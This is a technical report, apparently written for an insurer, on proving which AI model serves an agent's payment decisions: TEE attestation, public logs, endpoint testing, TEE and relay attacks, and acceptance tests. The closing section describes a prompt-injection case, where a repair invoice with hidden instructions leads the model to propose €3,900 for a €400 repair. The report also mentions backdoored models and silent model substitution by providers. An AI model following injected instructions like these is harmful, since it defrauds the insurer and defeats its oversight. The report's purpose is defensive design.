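If the provider runs the model in a TEE, hardware can vouch for the software that signs the receipt. Krishnan, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Inference Chain for AI Agent Computational Provenance*, set out a way to attach this evidence to an OAuth token. Theirs is an individual IETF draft that was due to expire on 19 September. For each answer, the system records an entry such as this one, shortened here:

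```
{
  "type": "tee_attestation",
  "sub": "spiffe://provider.example/inference/large",
  "model_id": "large-5.2",
  "model_fingerprint": "sha256:41ce...",
  "input_hash": "sha256:e07b...",
  "output_hash": "sha256:5d12...",
  "quote": { "enclave_measurement": "...", "report_data": "..." },
  "iat": 1796634120,
  "inference_sig": "eyJ..."
}
```

The entries go into an append-only registry. The token contains only the registry's address and the root of a Merkle tree over the entries, so it stays small even though each hardware report takes 2 to 4 kB. The payment service would handle the €400 proposal as follows:

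1. It reads the root from the token and fetches the entry from the registry.
2. It checks the hardware's certificates, including whether the manufacturer has revoked them, and then the signature on the report.
3. It compares the TEE's measurement with the expected one.
4. It confirms that `report_data`, the field that software may fill, covers the hashes of this request and this answer.
5. It compares the answer's hash with the one in a companion record of the content that agents produced.

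Krishnan and colleagues would have services skip the inference check for reading data and require the hardware check for financial decisions.

Their procedure has a gap if the provider uses a generic loader. The measurement in step 3 would then be the same for every model, and step 4 covers the request and the answer but not the model fingerprint. The entry's own signature would then be the only evidence for the fingerprint. The provider should add the fingerprint to `report_data`, as the insurer's loader did with its model digest.

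The draft also assumes that an agent runs its own model. The draft's `sub` field identifies the agent that performed the inference and must match an entry in the token's chain of delegated agents. The claims agent doesn't run a model, so the provider's server would have to join that chain under its own SPIFFE ID. Federation would let the insurer check that ID.

Krishnan and colleagues treat physical attacks as outside the typical threat model, but these attacks deserve more weight here because the receipt is meant to check a provider that owns the building and the machines. The draft limits its other option, zero-knowledge proofs, to models of about 100 million parameters, but newer systems such as FlashProve can handle larger ones.

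### What a public log can catch

A dishonest provider could sign one statement for the insurer and a different one for an auditor. A public append-only log makes this harder. Web browsers already rely on such logs to expose certificates that an authority should not have issued.

Suppose the provider logs a signed statement that, from 1 December, `large-5.2` has the fingerprint `41ce...`. Every customer can check its receipts against that statement. If the provider quietly moves the insurer to weights with the fingerprint `77d0...` and the receipts contain that fingerprint, they won't match the statement. To hide this, the provider could show the insurer a different version of the log. The insurer and the auditor would discover the difference by comparing the signed roots they received, or an independent witness could compare them.

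The log can reveal inconsistent statements, but if the provider serves `77d0...` and signs `41ce...` every time, the log shows no inconsistency. A silent substitution leaves the visible gap Easton hopes for only if the provider stops signing or contradicts itself. Rotzin writes each session's Merkle root to a public blockchain, which prevents anyone from quietly rewriting the record later but has the same limit. Receipts from a TEE address false statements, and the log helps everyone check that the same list of approved loaders and models applies to them all.

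Logged hashes can also leak information. An outsider could recover a predictable message such as "Set the payment to €400" by hashing it with every likely amount until one matches. The insurer should ask for a random value in each hash, or for a log that publishes only the roots.

### What providers offer, and why they hold back

In late 2026, an insurer should expect a large provider to supply only a model name, and should negotiate for anything stronger. Easton wrote in June that logged, provider-signed receipts for each message did not yet exist at scale, which agrees with Sharif's findings. The TEE design from Pattern Labs and Anthropic shows that a major provider has studied the problem, but it is a reference design, not a service customers can order.

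Providers have good reasons for secrecy. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without paying for it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic add that owners want to hide the architecture and prevent people from reconstructing the model from the deployed system. The owner of a model with dangerous capabilities may want to keep the weights from its own staff. Serving details are also sensitive. Quantisation and batching details reveal costs to competitors, and a description of the safety classifiers would help people evade them.

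A digest avoids most of these objections, since nobody can recover weights from a hash. It does reveal when the provider updates a model and whether two products share one. A provider that minds this could give each customer a different commitment:

commitment = SHA-256(customer's random salt ‖ model digest ‖ digest of serving settings)

The provider keeps the salt secret, and the TEE's loader recomputes the commitment at startup. As long as the commitment stays the same, the insurer knows it is getting the model and settings it tested in October, without learning what they are.

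An auditor can supply that meaning. Under a confidentiality agreement, the auditor receives the salt, examines the files and the loader, and signs a statement that this commitment stands for `large-5.2` at 8-bit precision with a particular set of safeguards. This kind of review has a precedent. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that outsiders can't easily verify a cloud company's limits on its own operators, and that Amazon had a third party examine those limits in its Nitro system.

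The auditor's statement lapses whenever any part it covers changes. If the provider adjusts its classifiers every week, it should commit to them separately, so that each adjustment doesn't require another audit of the weights.

### Testing the endpoint from outside

The insurer can still test the model's answers without the provider's cooperation. It sends the same prompts many times to a trusted reference and to the endpoint, then checks whether both sets of answers come from the same distribution. Comparing single answers wouldn't work, because the same model often answers a prompt differently each time.

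Gao, Liang and Guestrin developed this approach in *Model Equality Testing* (2024). Their best tests use a measure called maximum mean discrepancy. If x and x′ are reference answers to a prompt, y and y′ are the endpoint's answers, and k scores the similarity of two strings, then

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

The value is zero if answers from different sources are, on average, as similar as answers from the same source. To judge whether an observed value is large, a tester can shuffle the answers between the two groups many times and count how often the shuffled groups give a value at least as large.

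A simple string comparison detected a range of alterations with a median power of 77.4%, using an average of ten samples per prompt. In summer 2024, the researchers tested 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta released. A different model could cause such a difference, but so could quantisation, a watermark or a software fault.

A more recent audit found fewer problems, but it used a different method and examined a different market. BazaarLink Research's *Model Substitution in the Black-Box LLM API Resale Market* (2026) covers 171 resellers' endpoints, which the company probed 625 times over two weeks in April. It combined clues from the responses' format with behavioural fingerprints of model families and versions. Ten endpoints showed at least one sign of substitution, and two of the 149 with enough data for a stricter test showed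 signs repeatedly.

The validation behind those numbers was small. The method caught 17 of 18 staged substitutions and raised no false alarms on six genuine models. With only six genuine models tested, the false-alarm rate could be as high as 39% at 95% confidence, so all ten single signals could be mistakes. The two repeated signals are less likely to be mistakes. The true number of substitutions could also be higher, because an endpoint that recognises test traffic can send it to the genuine model.

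The insurer can't generate reference answers for a closed model because it doesn't have the weights. It can instead compare the model's current answers with those saved on the day it approved the model, or compare answers from the provider's own API with answers from the same model on a cloud platform. These tests can detect a change over time or a difference between the two routes, but they can't identify which model is running. Fable 5's new classifier, for example, could have changed the test results without any change to the weights.

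Even a good test makes a poor basis for approving a single payment. Suppose the insurer sends 25 prompts ten times each every day and uses a 5% false-alarm rate. An honest provider would trigger about 18 alarms a year. If the chance of a swap on any given day is 1% and the test's power is 77.4%, the probability that an alarm is genuine is

(0.01 × 0.774) ÷ (0.01 × 0.774 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 14%

Waiting for alarms on two consecutive days would cut false alarms to about one a year, if the days are independent. By the second alarm, the agent would have processed 20,000 claims, and the test would cover only 500 test answers, not the model's answer for claim 48213. The insurer should mix the test prompts with ordinary traffic so that the provider can't easily recognise them. After an alarm, it can lower the payment limits, repeat the test with more samples and ask the provider what changed.

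## Checking the combined system against attack and failure

Requiring two proofs for a payment helps only if an attacker has to defeat them separately. In the earlier arrangement, where the insurer runs its own inference servers, the payment service checks both an SVID and a signed result about the model.

### Whether the two proofs are independent

If the insurer's model check is a plug-in that hashes the files on disk, both the plug-in and the SPIRE agent depend on the machine's operating system. Anyone who controls the operating system can give both of them false information, so the two claims the payment service receives are not independent.

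With a TEE, the CPU signs the evidence about the loader with a key that the machine's administrator doesn't hold. *PAL*M* (2026), a design for attesting large models on Intel TDX and an NVIDIA H100, assumes that the attacker already controls the host. The dependencies of the two designs are:

```
Node software supplies both proofs
  operating system -> SPIRE agent  -> SVID         -> payment service
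  operating system -> file hashing -> model digest -> payment service

Hardware signs the model evidence
  operating system -> SPIRE agent  -> SVID         -> payment service
  CPU key + loader -> verifier     -> model result -> payment service
```

The second design loses its independence if software on the node evaluates the evidence, as the custom SPIRE selector does. The payment service therefore needs the verifier's signed result and shouldn't infer the model's identity from the SVID.

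If an issuer grants SVIDs on TEE evidence alone, anyone who can forge that evidence can also get an SVID. The issuer should also require that the request come from a known machine.

A rough calculation shows how much a shared component matters. Suppose an intruder has a 2% chance of faking each proof separately and a 0.5% chance of taking over something that both depend on:

0.005 + 0.995 × (0.02 × 0.02) ≈ 0.54%

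Without the shared component, the chance would be 0.04%. The numbers are invented, but a small shared weakness can easily add more risk than everything else combined. At the insurer, the likely shared weaknesses are the cloud account that administers both SPIRE and the verifier, the pipeline that builds their software, and the single list of approved digests.

### An attacker who controls a node

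*The Machine With Many Faces* (Garzi, 2026) reports research by Unit 42 finding that an attacker with root access to a Kubernetes node can obtain the identities of other workloads on it. Unit 42 had not seen anyone use the technique in a real attack. Garzi advises organisations to assume that root access to a node exposes every identity assigned to it.

Credential theft in Kubernetes is common enough to plan for. *Kubernetes attack surface explodes* (van Klinken, 2026) reports that Unit 42 found signs of token theft in 22% of cloud environments in 2025. Those tokens give access to Kubernetes itself, so the figure doesn't measure theft of SVIDs.

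If an attacker gains root on the inference server's node, the name `/inference/claims` no longer proves that the approved server is calling. The hardware evidence is still reliable, because the attacker can't make the CPU report the approved loader for a different program. A service that requires a model result will see that the stolen SVID's key doesn't match the one in the evidence. This mismatch is the clearest sign of the theft, and a service that checks only SVIDs will miss it.

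Model evidence helps much less if the claims agent runs on the same node as the inference server. An attacker who broke into that node could take the agent's identity, send model A a false claim and get a genuine receipt for the answer. Only the handler's delegation would limit the payment. The insurer should keep the agent and the inference server on separate nodes and use the parent ID in each registration entry to limit which nodes can obtain that identity. It can also count the entries for each node to see how many identities a single break-in would expose.

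Root access also lets an attacker stop the server. NVIDIA still trusts the platform operator to keep it available, since confidential computing can't prevent someone from deleting a pod or blocking its network.

### Attacks on the TEE

Someone who extracts a TEE's attestation key can sign evidence for any loader and any model digest. The model result then becomes worthless, but the SVID is unaffected if its issuer doesn't rely on that evidence. The forgery may be undetectable from the evidence. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) extracted keys from Intel machines that had a fully trusted, up-to-date status. They also passed NVIDIA's GPU attestation with a report from another computer while running the work unprotected. The insurer's link between its CPU and GPU reports would also fail, because that link depends on the CPU's evidence.

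| Attack | Access needed | Cost | Vendor response |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap, September 2025 | Physical, machines with DDR4 memory | Under $1,000 and 45 minutes | Outside the threat model |
| Battering RAM, 2025 | Physical, machines with DDR4 memory | Low | Outside the threat model |
| TEE.fail, October 2025 | Physical, machines with newer DDR5 memory | Under $1,000 | Outside the threat model, and Intel can't fix current CPUs with a microcode update |
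| Fabricked, April 2026 | Control of the cloud host | Software only | AMD firmware updates for Zen 3, Zen 4 and Zen 5 |
| BadFuse, reported to AMD in April 2026 | Control of the host and its firmware | Software only | AMD's expert saw no need for action |

*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* is the source for WireTap's cost. Earlier research estimated that the equipment for such memory attacks cost about $170,000, so the new prices bring them within a hobbyist's reach. SecurityWeek reports that Intel and AMD responded to TEE.fail much as they had to the two earlier memory attacks. Tom's Hardware describes the Fabricked updates.

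#### Proving where the machine is

The vendors' position is reasonable for a machine in a guarded data centre. But ordinary attestation doesn't show whether the machine is in one, and an attacker could forge evidence with a processor at home. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) describes a partial hardware defence, a memory check at boot that the attestation report records as complete, but Battering RAM evades checks that run only at boot.

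Chuang and colleagues recommend accepting only processors known to be in secure locations. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, gives a way to do this with ordinary certificates:

1. The organisation that manages a machine reads the processor's unique identifier from data that the manufacturer has signed.
2. It issues a certificate for that identifier under its own authority.
3. The verifier checks the attestation evidence as usual.
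4. The verifier then compares the identifier from the evidence with the one in the organisation's certificate, and rejects the machine if they differ.

An attacker who extracts a key from a processor at home still fails step 4, because the manufacturer's certificate ties that key to that processor. The extra check took about 5 milliseconds on Intel TDX. The organisation can also revoke a machine's certificate without waiting for the manufacturer.

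On rented machines, the cloud provider would have to issue the certificates. Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements offer a similar check, but only for Intel's TEEs. AMD has a version for cloud providers. None of these helps against an attack by an employee with access to the data centre. The insurer would also need a separate inventory for its GPUs.

#### Attacks that need no physical access

Guarding the building doesn't stop Fabricked or BadFuse. The verifier can require the updated firmware to address Fabricked, but that isn't enough for BadFuse, which lets an attacker forge a valid report for any firmware version. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) demonstrated BadFuse on AMD's EPYC Milan, the first processor generation with SEV-SNP.

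AMD's expert reasoned that the attack first requires MilanLaunchy, which exploits a vulnerability AMD had already disclosed. AMD's remedy works only if customers can recognise old firmware from its attestation report. Shen and Qin's result means they can't, so the insurer should refuse model evidence from Milan processors.

Other attacks leak information without forging evidence. TDXRay, for instance, traces which parts of memory a TDX virtual machine uses. AMD's *TDXRay* bulletin describes the techniques as already known and outside the threat model for AMD's own products. The insurer's main concern would be leaks of claimants' data.

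### Genuine evidence from another machine

In a relay attack, the evidence is genuine but describes a different machine from the one at the other end of the connection. In *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026) examined seven ways of tying evidence to a TLS connection during the handshake. They proved all seven insecure using ProVerif, a tool for analysing protocols mathematically.

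By September, they had counted 11 published vulnerability records, some for the same flaw, with severity scores from 7.4 to 9.1 out of 10. One of these flaws affects Cocos AI, a confidential computing system for AI, on AMD and Intel hardware. Its score of 7.5 is higher than the 5.9 that an earlier version of the draft at the IETF lists for Fabricked. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-33697* (2026) recorded no exploitation of the Cocos flaw in March.

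Researchers disagree about the remedy. Ritz and colleagues allow the value that ties evidence to a session to be public, because each session produces a different one. Sardar and colleagues object to a current draft for attestation during the handshake because the value it uses contains no shared secret. They argue that attesting after the handshake may solve the problem and would make attestation during the handshake unnecessary.

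Sakurai argues that a robust binding fails only if a private key leaks, which under Sakurai's assumptions requires a physical attack. If so, processor certificates would also protect against relay attacks. Sardar and colleagues maintain that relay attacks work without physical access.

The insurer doesn't have to settle this dispute. It can attest after the handshake, use a secret value from the session, and check the processor's identifier too.

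A relay breaks the link between the model and the connection, but to pass mutual TLS the attacker still needs the private key of an SVID for `/inference/claims`. In the header scheme, the key comparison imposes the same requirement. The most likely sign of a relay, if there is one, is one server's evidence arriving from an unexpected address.

### A proxy that removes the attestation headers

A faulty or malicious proxy can delete the attestation headers and forward the rest of the request. The identity and proof tokens remain valid, so a service that treats attestation as optional will accept the request without any evidence about the model. Reddy and Ritz require a service to return a 403 error if its policy requires attestation and the headers are missing. Deleting the headers then causes an outage, which is safer than accepting a request without attestation.

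The service's own configuration must require attestation, because a proxy could also remove a marker from the request. While the insurer is updating its callers, some services will have to accept requests without attestation. Each exception should name the caller and have an end date.

A sudden rise in 403 errors behind one gateway suggests that the gateway is dropping headers. If the sender's proof token lists the attestation header's hash, the service can also detect that the sender attached the header and something removed it later.

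### A wrong digest on the approved list

If someone adds model B's digest to the approved list, model B passes every check even though the insurer never tested it. The hardware still reports the digest correctly, and the SVID still identifies the server.

If someone replaces model A's digest by mistake, the problem shows up quickly because A's servers stop getting valid results, but an extra digest causes no errors. The insurer can find extra digests by having a separate machine download each approved release every day, verify its signature, recompute the digest and compare it with the list. Any digest without a matching release and test report should trigger an alert. Two-person approval makes the error less likely, but only if the second person recomputes the digest rather than reading the first person's copy.

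### A compromised verifier or issuer

Someone who controls the verifier can sign a result for model A while a server runs model B. This doesn't change the SVID or the hardware's original evidence, so a second verifier with the same evidence would produce a result for model B. The loader could send a copy of its evidence to a verifier that another team runs, and the payment service could require both results for large payments.

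Ritz and colleagues require a service that uses a remote verifier to authenticate the verifier and confirm that its policy matches the service's needs. Sakurai goes further and has each recipient check the hardware evidence itself. This leaves no central verifier to attack, but the insurer would have to maintain attestation code in every service.

An attacker with the SPIRE server's signing keys can create any name in the trust domain, but a fake inference server still needs a model result for its own key. A fake claims agent can again obtain genuine receipts from model A, although it still needs a handler's delegation. The insurer should compare the certificate serial numbers in its services' logs with SPIRE's audit log. A serial number that appears in the services' logs but not in SPIRE's suggests that someone else has the signing key.

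A component that checks other software can itself give an attacker access, as happened with Kyverno, a policy engine for Kubernetes. Cohen's *How a URL Parser Differential Broke Kyverno’s Namespace Isolation* describes a vulnerability with the maximum severity score of 10. A user restricted to one part of a cluster could use Kyverno's high privileges to reach the rest. About 4% of the enterprise networks observed by the security company Akamai ran a vulnerable version, and version 1.19.2 fixed the flaw. The insurer's verifier only needs to read evidence and sign results, so it should have no permission to administer the cluster. NVIDIA likewise gives the authority that releases model keys no control over Kubernetes by default.

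### A swap after the check

If someone replaces model A after a measurement, the old result remains valid for up to 15 minutes with the earlier example settings. The SVID still identifies the server, and the result is still a true record of what the server was running when it was measured. The next measurement normally detects the swap. Ritz and colleagues point out that a later check limits further exposure but doesn't protect data that has already been sent.

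The insurer could hold any payment above €1,000 until the next measurement confirms that model A is still in place. With measurements every ten minutes, a claimant would wait at most ten minutes longer if all went well. An attacker who swapped the model and restored it between measurements would still go undetected.

TLS lets two programs resume an earlier session with a shorter handshake, but the server may have changed models since then. Ritz and colleagues therefore don't carry attestation over to a resumed session.

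### An acceptance test

The insurer can test most of these defences in a staging environment, with a second inference server and a payment account that holds no money. Every test should start from a request that works and change only one thing.

| Test | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Approved model, recent result, matching key | The service accepts the request. |
| A changed model | The verifier refuses a new result, the issuer refuses a new SVID, and the security team gets an alert. The service returns 403 once the old result expires or the verifier cancels it. |
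| A valid result that is older than the limit | The service returns 403 and logs "stale". A retry with fresh evidence succeeds. |
| No attestation header | The service returns 403 and logs "missing". |
| Both an evidence header and a result header | The service returns 400. |
| A genuine result for the second server's key | The service returns 403, logs "key mismatch" and alerts the security team. |
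| Evidence from a processor that isn't on the insurer's list | The verifier refuses to issue a result. |
| A resumed TLS session | The service requires new attestation before it accepts sensitive requests. |
| An unavailable verifier | Current results work until they expire. After that, the agent can pay at most €100 per claim and €10,000 in total. |
| An unavailable verifier, after the server's last result showed an unapproved model | The service refuses all payments. |

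The first test matters because a service that refused everything would pass many of the others. Testers also have to read the logs, since several faults produce the same 403 error. If a service rejects the mismatched key only because the result has also expired, the key check may not work.

To test for a changed model, the testers should alter the weights, adapter, tokenizer and adapter scale one at a time. Any change that goes undetected is outside the digest, and the insurer can then decide whether that is acceptable. The testers should repeat the whole set of tests through each gateway and after every update to the loader, the verifier or SPIRE.

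### The right model can still be wrong

Suppose a repair invoice contains hidden instructions to approve a higher amount. Model A processes the invoice and proposes €3,900 for a €400 repair. The insurer pays because every check passes: the agent's SVID is valid, the digest is model A's, the evidence is 20 seconds old, and the handler's delegation allows up to €4,000.

*AMD SEV-SNP* states that "Attestation proves what code was loaded, not that the code is correct." The same limit applies to model weights. If model A has a hidden backdoor or judges some claimants unfairly, the hardware will still confirm each time that the insurer is running model A.

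Better attestation can't remove this limit, because the digest stays the same whatever the model reads. Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026), in *Who Governs the Machine?*, note that documents, emails and web pages can all carry hidden instructions, which fixed access rules can't detect. They also warn that individually authorised steps can add up to something nobody approved. For example, forty payments of €400 to the same repair shop might each pass the insurer's policy, even though nobody approved the €16,000 total.

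Attestation makes the insurer's other safeguards more reliable. Safety tests from October apply in December only if the same model is still running, which attestation can confirm. But to catch the €3,900 payment before it goes out, the insurer still needs ordinary code that compares the proposal with the invoice total, or a handler who reads the invoice.
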